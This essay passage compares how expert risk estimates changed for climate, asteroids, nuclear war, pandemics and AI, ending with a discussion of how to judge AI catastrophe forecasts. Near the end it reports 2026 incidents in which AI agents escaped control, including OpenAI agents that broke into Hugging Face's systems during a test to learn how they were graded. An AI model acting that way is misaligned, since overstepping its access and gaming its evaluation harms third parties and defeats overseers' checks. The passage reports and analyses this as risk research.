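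Multiplying steps can also push an estimate down. A reader has to judge each probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to do honestly. By the fifth step, power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and the world has failed to prevent it. That failure suggests the world is less able to prevent the rest, and anyone who forgets it will set the probability too low. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own values. Splitting the estimate into steps helped them see where they disagreed but did not bring them closer to agreement, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to at least 77%.

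In May 2022 Carlsmith added a short note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new values for the six steps, so readers can't trace the increase to a particular step. In a 2023 essay he warned against becoming predictably more worried as AI grows more impressive. Someone who expects to be more alarmed by the next system should be more alarmed already. For the same reason, astronomers could not have predicted a further rise in the impact odds for asteroid 2024 YR4, since the odds would already have included any rise they expected.

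### The Lancet Commission of 2026

The latest attempt to compare hazards comes from a health commission set up by *The Lancet*. IHME, the Seattle health-statistics institute that supplies one of the commission's two chairs, announced the project in December 2022. The announcement named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body weight and drug-resistant infections as subjects (IHME 2022). It did not mention AI, but it left room for threats that might emerge. The commissioners presented their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026, with malicious use of AI and nuclear war at the top of a list of 17 threats.

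*Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that the 37 commissioners covered 204 countries and territories and plan to update the results every year. Their main unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, they modelled a best and a worst plausible future from 2025 to 2100 and took the difference as the loss that policy could avoid. Obesity has the largest avoidable loss, at 23.1 billion DALYs, compared with about half a billion DALYs lost to COVID-19.

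The commissioners put nuclear war and AI in a separate top tier because of their "extinction potential" (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). Asteroids and supervolcanoes could also cause extinction in theory, but the commissioners left them out as too improbable this century. They also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

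The Commission's report gives the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces both estimates to the 2022 tournament, so the report adds no independent support for them. They also fit the Commission's category of malicious use, which includes the design of biological weapons, only loosely, because the tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI.

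As a rough calculation on the Commission's scale, if extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of 8 billion people, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. A 0.4% probability gives an expected loss of 1.3 billion DALYs, barely above the 1 billion that the commissioners required for the other 15 threats, and a 3% probability gives 9.6 billion. Both are well below the figure for obesity. The calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born, and for Leslie and Ord those people are much of the reason to care about extinction.

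### Whether the AI figures have risen

Public statements make estimates of AI risk appear to have risen steeply. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. Anderson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the chance of annihilation at 20%.

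Those numbers come from different people answering different questions. Hubinger's number is about everyone dying, while Amodei's phrase could cover much milder disasters. Reporters also quote individuals because their numbers are striking, so a researcher who would say 1% seldom makes the news.

Where the question stayed the same, the median answer hardly moved. The AI researchers' median was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, with a dip to 2% in between. The Oxford conference's median in 2008 was also 5%, though for extinction before 2100. Ord's estimate was twice as high, at 10%, but it covered more kinds of outcome over a longer period. The tournament's lower figures came from new participants and a strict definition of extinction. Carlsmith is the only clear case of someone raising their answer to the same question, from 5% to more than 10%.

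After 2022, forecasters had good reason to raise estimates that have a deadline, because those estimates include the chance that very capable AI arrives before the deadline. Ord's 10% was roughly a 50% chance that such AI arrives this century multiplied by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who kept the 20% but now thought arrival 90% likely would say 18%. The superforecasters' conditional answers also support raising the estimates. But the 0.4% and 3% that the Lancet Commission published in October 2026 date from a tournament that closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

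## Which revisions followed evidence and which followed social pressures

Estimates of AI risk have changed little where the question stayed the same, and no outcome has yet shown whether they should have changed. The older hazards have a longer record, and we can often tell from it why an estimate changed. Estimates can change because of new evidence, a change in the hazard, a change in the question or social pressure, and sometimes for more than one of these reasons.

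### Thirteen revisions compared

In the table, "direction" refers to the change in estimated danger. The last column grades how well the record supports the stated cause, not the accuracy of the new figure, which can follow from good evidence and still be wrong.

| Estimate and dates | Old figure | New figure | Direction | Main cause | Confidence in cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity, 1979–2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 1.5–4.5 °C | No net change | Evidence and social pressure | Medium |
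| Climate sensitivity, 2013–2021 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5–4 °C | Narrower, mostly at the low end | Evidence | High |
| Highest emissions scenario, 2010s–2020s | "Business as usual" | Implausible | Down | Hazard and question | Medium |
| Average deaths from asteroids, 1993–2004 | 3,000 a year | 1,090 a year | Down | Evidence | High |
| Near-term deaths from asteroids, 2004–2011 | 1,090 a year | About 155 a year, as forecast for a 90% complete survey | Down | Evidence | High |
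| Impacts by objects tens of metres wide, 2013 | Earlier rate | Up to ten times higher | Up | Evidence | Medium |
| Ozone loss in a large nuclear war, 1975–1982 | About half | No large loss | Down | Hazard (smaller warheads) | Medium |
| Cooling of land after a large nuclear war, 1983–1990 | 30–40 °C | 10–20 °C on average in midsummer | Down | Evidence | High |
| Cooling after a war with 100 small bombs, 2007–2018 | 1.25 °C, lasting over a decade | Much smaller, gone within five years | Down, disputed | Question (which city burns) and evidence | Low |
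| Swine flu epidemic, March 1976 | 2–20%, advisers' private view | Certain, according to the health secretary | Up | Social pressure | High |
| Deaths in a bird flu pandemic, September 2005 | 5–150 million | 2–7.4 million | Down | Social pressure | Medium |
| Epidemic as intense as COVID-19, 2021–2023 | 1.7% a year | 0.8% a year | Down | Evidence (corrected error) | High |
| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, 2019–2025 | 0.5–2.3% a year, influenza only | 2–3% a year | Up | Evidence and question, some social pressure | Medium |

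Evidence was the only main cause of six revisions. Social pressure was the only main cause of two, and both took less than a week. In 1976, five days after the advisers met, the health secretary stated that there would be an epidemic. In 2005, the WHO distanced itself from David Nabarro's upper figure after a day. No new data explain either change. Officials changed what they told others, but the researchers' own estimates stayed the same.

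Social pressure is harder to detect in published research, where it may delay or prevent a revision. The main example is the estimated range of climate sensitivity. The IPCC raised the lower end of the range in 2007 but returned to the 1979 range in 2013.

### The persistent climate range and the speed of light

Measurements of the speed of light are a useful comparison, because physicists now know the right answer. In 1935 an experiment in California gave a value of 299,774 km per second. Over the next six years, physicists using other methods got values between 299,771 and 299,776. Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements and in 1942 recommended 299,776, with a standard error of 4. The true value is about 299,792, four standard errors away. If Birge's standard error had been accurate, a miss that large would happen about once in 16,000 cases.

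*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) describes how the agreement broke down. British engineers who guided wartime bombers by radar found that the official speed of light gave them the wrong distances. By 1950, new measurements had settled close to the modern value. Birge later calculated that the eight earlier results had agreed about twice as closely as their stated errors implied. He thought that an experimenter with an odd result looks for faults in the apparatus only until the result comes close to the accepted value. Each correction may be genuine, but experimenters who search less carefully once a result looks right will leave some errors uncorrected.

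Other physical constants show a pattern similar to that of the speed of light. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of several constants and counted how often a new result lay more than 2.3 standard errors from the old one. With accurate, normally distributed errors, this should happen about 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it happened between 10% and 40% of the time. In one case from particle physics, six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard errors. At the time, nobody could find anything in the experiments to explain the gap.

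Physicists had therefore understated their errors and reported values that clustered around earlier ones. Bailey's data help to separate these two mistakes, because they include studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or one another's results. In those studies, 12% of pairs of results differed by more than five times their combined stated error. For normally distributed errors, the share would be less than one in a million. So scientists understate their errors even when they have no accepted value to copy. The share was lower in fields where researchers usually know what others have found, at about 3% in nuclear physics and 2% in particle physics and medicine. This closer agreement may come from clustering, but researchers in those fields may also be better at estimating their errors.

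The climate range that the IPCC adopted in 2021 lay entirely inside its old one, unlike the new value for the speed of light, which lay far outside the old margin of error. On present evidence, anchoring probably helped to keep the climate range wider than it needed to be, especially at the low end, but it didn't keep climate scientists at a wrong value.

This test is limited because a range 3 °C wide is much easier to stay inside than Birge's ±4 km per second, and because nobody yet knows the true sensitivity, so the 2021 range could itself be a cluster. The mixed verdict in the table still seems right. Evidence explains why the range lasted so long, but the return to exactly 1.5 °C in 2013 looks more like a preference for a familiar number.

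### Consensus and the less alarming answer

Large assessments may also err because their authors have to agree. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet had recently begun to change much faster than the models allowed, so the authors did not trust the models to predict how the ice would flow. According to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, the IPCC authors could have used the models with warnings attached, published several rough estimates, or called their range a probable lower bound. Instead they assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

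Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in the same year that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Van der Sluijs (2010) complained more broadly that seeking consensus gives too little exposure to scientific and political dissent. The IPCC's rules allow formal minority reports on its summaries, but authors rarely use them, according to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*. Hulme also gives the case for consensus, which is that if experts with the same evidence can't agree, readers may suspect that they haven't tried hard enough or that their personal values have affected their reasoning. Several of the sea-level authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had.

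Brysse and colleagues think a scientific consensus leaves out alarming extremes more often than reassuring ones, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They point out that in 2001 the IPCC expected the sea to rise by less than 2 mm a year, while the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm a year. One of the scientists they interviewed, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate assessors' own best guesses were often more pessimistic than the ones they published.

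Their explanation is that scientists value restraint, and that colleagues and critics punish a false alarm more than a missed danger. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unusually warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. Severe Arctic ozone loss occurred later, in 2011.

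The evidence for this habit is suggestive but thin. Brysse and colleagues relied on a few comparisons that other scientists had already made, with overlapping data, and they acknowledge that other explanations are possible. One comparison shows that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted too much warming. In another, rapid growth in emissions was taken as a sign that scientists had been too cautious, but researchers have since judged the highest emissions scenarios implausible, so it would now count against the idea that they were. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote both this study and the 2007 criticism of consensus, so the two are not fully independent.

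Among the thirteen revisions, the 2005 bird flu forecast fits the theory best, because an institution replaced one official's alarming figure with a milder one. Other cases don't fit, such as nuclear winter, where the scientists chose severe scenarios and publicised them before the full paper appeared. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency to prefer milder estimates is stronger in groups writing assessments than in individuals, which would explain the difference, but they did not test this.

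### Whether politics produced the nuclear autumn

Political pressure is a poor explanation for the milder estimate of nuclear winter that Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published in 1986. It appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, a policy journal, and defence officials had good reason to welcome it. But several groups had already found milder cooling with three-dimensional models, and the TTAPS group, which had made the original estimate and had the most to lose, accepted a lower figure in 1990.

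Retellings also made the fall look larger than it was. Ossoff (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contrasts a 1983 model of a planet covered entirely in land with a 1986 model that included oceans. This describes the models accurately, but the 1983 paper also gave a rough correction for the oceans, which removed part of the difference.

Martin concluded that political interests seemed to have influenced how much attention scientists paid to nuclear winter, some of the assumptions in their models, and the criticisms of the theory. The effect on attention is the clearest. Many policymakers took "nuclear autumn" to mean that the theory had failed, and research almost stopped. Scouras and colleagues add that governments also lost interest because the proposed policy solutions were impractical. Evidence led scientists to predict less cooling, but politics probably helped to stop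 anyone from checking the new figures for about fifteen years.

A revision can also follow the evidence and still move away from the truth, a pattern some climate researchers call negative learning. Chlorofluorocarbons are gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Between 1979 and 1984, after chemists improved their measurements of the reactions involved, reports from the US National Academy of Sciences cut the ozone loss expected from these gases from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. In 1985 British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which the models had missed because they left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. *Learning about ozone depletion*, a review by Paul Crutzen and Michael Oppenheimer, warns that scientific learning is most likely to mislead policymakers when researchers combine a few observations with a simplified model of a complex system.

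Nuclear winter research in the 1980s fits that description. Its models did not extend high enough for smoke to rise as far as it does in the 2007 simulations, where soot lasts for years. If those simulations are right, the scientists of 1986 improved the estimate of how cold it would get but were misled about how long the cold would last. That remains uncertain because nobody knows how much soot burning cities would send that high. The idea of negative learning is also easy to misuse, since anyone who dislikes a revision can call it that, and only later evidence can show whether they were right.

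### Asteroids, where the count is firmer than the death toll

Scientists' dislike of drama probably slowed acceptance of the idea that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Brysse and colleagues cite this as a case in which scientists had no obvious political or commercial reason to resist. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist, wrote in 1982 that a colleague would probably recommend a hypothesis that fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Astronomers who wanted telescopes, however, had an incentive to stress the danger. Neither the dislike of drama nor the desire for telescopes easily explains why the estimates later fell.

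Before the survey reached its target, Clark Chapman had published a forecast that the estimate of deaths from asteroids would fall to about 155 a year. His forecast is good evidence that the counting, rather than NASA's wish for a success, produced the lower figure. The best argument for social influence is that NASA could claim success by reporting that most of the large asteroids were harmless, but astronomers can recalculate an asteroid's orbit from the published observations, and each new sighting tests the result.

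Judgement had more influence on the estimated death toll, which depends partly on how much energy an impact needs to cause a global catastrophe. Telescope observations cannot settle that threshold. David Morrison and colleagues thought it could be a tenth of their main figure. An asteroid's energy rises with the cube of its width at a given speed and density, so the smallest asteroid that could cause a global catastrophe would then be about 0.7 to 0.9 km wide instead of 1.5 to 2 km. There are more asteroids of that size, and the surveys have found a smaller share of them. The risk would still have fallen, but from a higher starting point and by a smaller fraction.

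### Whether COVID-19 made forecasters too worried

Some estimates of pandemic risk rose after 2020, but estimates for a repeat of the 1918 influenza did not. This suggests that the increases weren't only due to COVID-19 being fresh in forecasters' minds. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily remember an example, but that effect should have raised the 1918 estimates too.

Seeing one pandemic like COVID-19 justified much of the rise in the estimated risk of such pandemics, and modellers also widened the question from influenza to include coronaviruses. Together, these explain most of the rise better than social pressure does. Social pressure shows mainly in the timing, since the SARS outbreak of 2003 had already given modellers a reason to include coronaviruses.

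The difference may also be too small to need much explanation. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe research on past forecasts of population growth and energy use. The curve that best fits those forecasts implies that results fell more than two stated standard errors from the forecast almost half the time, rather than the expected 5%. Pandemic modelers have had far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. If their errors are anywhere near as large, a change from 0.5–2.3% to 2–3% could come from the choice of model alone.

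### Three generalisations that fail

Eight of the thirteen revisions lowered the estimated danger, but first estimates are not always too high. The estimate for small asteroid impacts rose by up to a factor of ten, and estimates of ozone loss after a war with 100 small bombs have risen since 2014. Some of the reductions also don't show that the first estimate was wrong, because circumstances changed. Warheads became smaller after 1975, and the outlook for emissions improved partly because renewable energy became cheaper.

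Contrary to another common belief, the tails don't always shrink as a science matures. They shrank with asteroid surveys, but not consistently with research on climate sensitivity. The 1979 report gave no probability for values above 4.5 °C. By 2007, after much more research, Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker's formula gave a 12% chance of exceeding 6 °C. That tail shrank only when researchers combined several kinds of evidence. For animal-borne outbreaks, the tail became heavier each time modellers added more years of data.

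Forecasters may remain just as overconfident even when their forecasts improve. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that American forecasts of 1990 energy use made in 1987 were generally more accurate than those made in 1983. But the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so their errors were as large as before relative to their stated uncertainty.

Political usefulness is only weak evidence that an estimate is wrong, because campaigners will quote a convenient figure whether or not it is true. Weapons scientists at Livermore claimed that the main danger came from asteroids only 4 to 20 metres wide. This claim suited a missile-like defence, and it relied on an error in physics. But the astronomers' estimate of how often large asteroids hit Earth was just as useful to people who wanted telescopes, and it changed little in later years. An estimate's usefulness is still a good reason to look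 closely at its untested assumptions.

### Why the sample is misleading

Famous scares are a biased sample of risk estimates. Suppose researchers make first estimates for 100 hazards, each with a true risk of 1% a year, and half the estimates come out at 0.5% and half at 2%. If only the high ones make the news, every famous estimate will later fall, even though the researchers guessed too low as often as too high. People also forget some alarming estimates, such as the one for nanotechnology weapons in the 2008 Oxford survey.

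A warning that people act on can look exaggerated to someone who judges it only by the outcome. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, so the worst predicted damage to the ozone layer didn't happen.

Four hazards are also too few to establish a general rule, and they are not independent. Research on asteroid dust influenced the first work on nuclear winter, and Carl Sagan took part in the debates about both. The thirteen revisions are a selection from a larger number, and a different selection would give different totals. Hindsight also affects judgments about what caused each revision, because it is easier to attribute a revision to evidence if it still looks right.

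The most serious problem is that none of the worst cases has happened. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasting as the classic example of reliable expert probabilities, because forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn the results. Forecasters of nuclear war have no such record to learn from. If the annual risk of a large nuclear war had been 1% since 1983, the chance of getting through the next 43 years without one would have been 65%. At 0.1%, it would have been 96%. The absence of a war therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.5, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

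The estimates for asteroids and nuclear winter involve the deaths of a quarter of humanity or more. Those death tolls depend on assumptions about how countries would share food and keep order, and nothing since 1980 has tested those assumptions on that scale. COVID-19 was a partial test, because it showed how a severe pandemic spreads through a modern economy, but it killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years.

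## How far the earlier record applies to AI estimates

COVID-19 was at least a partial test of pandemic forecasts, but nothing comparable has tested forecasts of AI catastrophe. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore the published probabilities. Others think it is more dangerous to assume that estimates of AI risk will fall with further study, as those for asteroids did.

### Reasons to discount the figures

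In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for discounting estimates of extinction risk from AI. They wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

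One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events, as car insurers do. People have compared AI catastrophe with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a reliable model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics gives a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a trusted model of either. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

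Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better using a standard scoring rule.

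The number is so large partly because luck on ordinary events makes the difference hard to detect. If both forecasters predict the same events, most of that luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A test of only rare events needs far fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that is good evidence that 1% was too high, because a correct 1% would produce this result only 5% of the time. But nobody has 300 past events that resemble human extinction, so a forecaster's general record is still weak evidence on this question.

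Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. Under the same scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a number near the top of the plausible range. This doesn't always distort the estimate. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right should report and act on about 0.5%.

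Self-selection is a stronger reason for suspicion. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Months of paid argument in the tournament barely changed participants' minds, as one would expect if their answers depended mainly on what they believed when they joined. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that the tournament's medians could anchor later forecasts. The Lancet Commission was still using those medians in October 2026.

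Other critics focus on incentives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while technology executives grow rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. But the median estimate at the Oxford conference was already 5% in 2008, seven years before OpenAI existed, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. AI companies may gain with investors by describing their products as dangerously powerful, but they also have an incentive to describe them as safe when they face regulation.

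Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the unstated assumptions behind predictions of AI catastrophe. They want regulators to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how organisations are using AI.

### What a government assumes when it has no number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a probability that nobody can explain to those people. They don't object in principle to giving a probability for an event that can happen only once, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defense of the practice in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

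But a government still has to decide, and its decision implies something about the probability. Suppose that a policy costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. On a simple cost-benefit test, the policy is worth adopting if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy. If the policy costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, it breaks even when p is 1 in 1,000. A government that rejects the policy because the risk is too small is acting as if p were lower than that, even if no official has written down a number.

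The decision implies only a limit on p, and a government may have other reasons to reject a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which would make r negative. A reader replied in the comments that anyone so uncertain about the risk can't be confident about the effect of restrictions either. Their advice is easier to defend when they recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. The reader added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A government still needs some idea of how wide the range is to apply this test.

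Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities in *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a speculative risk. By this they meant that research might show the true risk to be zero, as further observations did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. They did not classify nuclear war this way, because further observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

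The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, rejected this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, noting that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also argued that great uncertainty does not justify acting as if one were sure of being safe. In early March 2020, some people still thought a severe COVID-19 pandemic unlikely because the prediction required several unproven assumptions.

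2024 YR4 supports the reply. Astronomers warned the United Nations when the probability of impact passed 1%, although they knew more observations would probably bring it down to zero. But they had good reason to trust the 1% and could expect an answer soon, and neither is true of AI risk estimates. The COVID-19 example is also one-sided, since American officials acted on an uncertain warning of a pandemic in 1976 and it never came. Both cases favour acting on a stated probability and revising it as evidence arrives, rather than waiting for certainty.

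### A hazard that is still growing

AI systems are becoming more capable every year, so even a perfect study of today's systems would not settle the risk from later ones. Asteroid surveys did not have this problem, because large asteroids did not change while astronomers counted them.

If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year, the total over ten years is about 10%, and roughly half of that falls in the final year. At a constant 1 in 10,000, the total would be 0.1%. Nine years without a catastrophe would therefore be little reassurance about the tenth if the risk were growing like this. The long survival of *Homo sapiens* puts a limit on natural risks only because those risks have been roughly constant.

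Researchers also have no clear baseline for AI. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. Climate scientists can at least describe a world without policies to cut emissions, although they have argued about which scenario best represents it. But AI companies try to make their systems reliable and controllable because customers want that. If one forecaster counts this work as part of normal development and another leaves it out, they will give different probabilities even if they agree about everything else.

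### How well forecasters have done on AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

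| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the true factor is much smaller.

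Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tended to expect faster technical change in general.

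Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so there is no reason from these results to trust the worried participants more than the unworried, or the reverse.

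More recent forecasts were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In August 2025, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Few forecasters on the same panel expected more, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

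Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to score and included his own. But two of his own were much too low, so he was not selecting only forecasts that made him look right.

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, but those who expected the fastest progress did not. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two contributors to AI 2027, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this estimate to 75%. The record therefore doesn't show that every higher forecast would have been more accurate.

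In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that could prove them wrong. One was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction still holds, but only narrowly. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI has probably caught up with skilled forecasters on one leading test. In another contest, professional forecasters' average lead over a team of AI systems fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The remaining lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

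### Why accuracy about capabilities is not enough

Roughly, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

P(very capable AI in time) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

The forecasts that Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute scored are relevant mainly to the first factor. That factor cannot exceed 100%, so there is a limit to how much faster progress can raise the total unless it also raises the second factor. The superforecasters' median for extinction rose about fourfold when they assumed that AI would roughly match human abilities by 2070, but the AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters' original median. On these figures, disagreement about how soon such AI will arrive explains only part of the gap, and no resolved question has tested the rest of the disagreement.

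Faster progress may also affect the world less than people expect. Todd notes that most forecasters badly underestimated AI's abilities but correctly expected it to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Underestimating what AI can do therefore does not always lead forecasters to underestimate its effects.

Forecasts generally have a good record when outcomes arrive soon. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened. The exceptions included systematic errors in some areas with very serious consequences. The longest of those forecasts covered years, while most estimates of extinction risk from AI run to the end of the century.

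### Looking for a sky survey

Capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, are the closest equivalent to an asteroid survey. A survey lets astronomers rule out an asteroid as a threat for the next century, but an evaluation covers only one system, and a company may release a stronger one within months. Astronomers can also estimate how many large asteroids they have missed, whereas nobody can say how many dangerous abilities evaluators have not thought to test.

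A poor result on an evaluation may also mean only that the testers gave the system the wrong tools. A good result can be hard to interpret too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that exam scores do not even predict whether AI will replace workers, and suggest measuring how people do their jobs with and without it. The laboratory trial with novices took this approach for biology. Such trials are more informative than written tests, but they take so long that newer models may have surpassed those tested by the time the results come out.

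### Incidents and small outbreaks

Pandemic researchers estimate the risk of rare disasters partly from smaller outbreaks. For AI, the equivalent would be a record of incidents in which systems escaped human control. Several such incidents occurred in 2026. In the best known, OpenAI agents taking a test gained internet access and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

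Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe two common reactions to these incidents. Many AI safety researchers saw evidence that companies cannot yet make AI follow their intentions, and expected worse as agents became more capable. Security specialists mostly blamed a failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but admit that they had been too confident that companies would use them. The incidents show that agents can behave this way, but don't yet show how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents were running or how many incidents went unnoticed. For example, if recorded incidents doubled while the use of agents tripled, the rate would have fallen by a third.

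An analyst who estimates the risk of catastrophe from small incidents also has to assume that the same process produces both. Kapoor and Narayanan defend a version of this assumption, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They argue that misbehaviour will become visible and cause an outcry while the harm is still small, as it did in 2026. The AI Futures Project also expects progress to be continuous, but so fast once AI can improve itself that people might have little time to respond between a warning and a disaster.

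Carpenter and colleagues propose a substitute for the missing record. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would counter the tendency to expect only disasters that have happened before. Pandemic modellers also simulate disasters that have not happened, but they can check their assumptions about how disease spreads against real outbreaks. Underwriters of AI catastrophe would have no past claims to check their estimates against.

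### One measurement that could settle an argument

Measuring how much soot a burning city sends high into the atmosphere would settle much of the nuclear winter dispute, because researchers largely agree about what the soot would do there. For AI, the closest equivalent is measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects a loop of self-improvement that would make most current limits irrelevant. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his view of AI as a normal technology holds barring a discontinuity such as self-improvement. Both sides therefore have reason to care about the answer, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new organisation that will gather evidence on this question.

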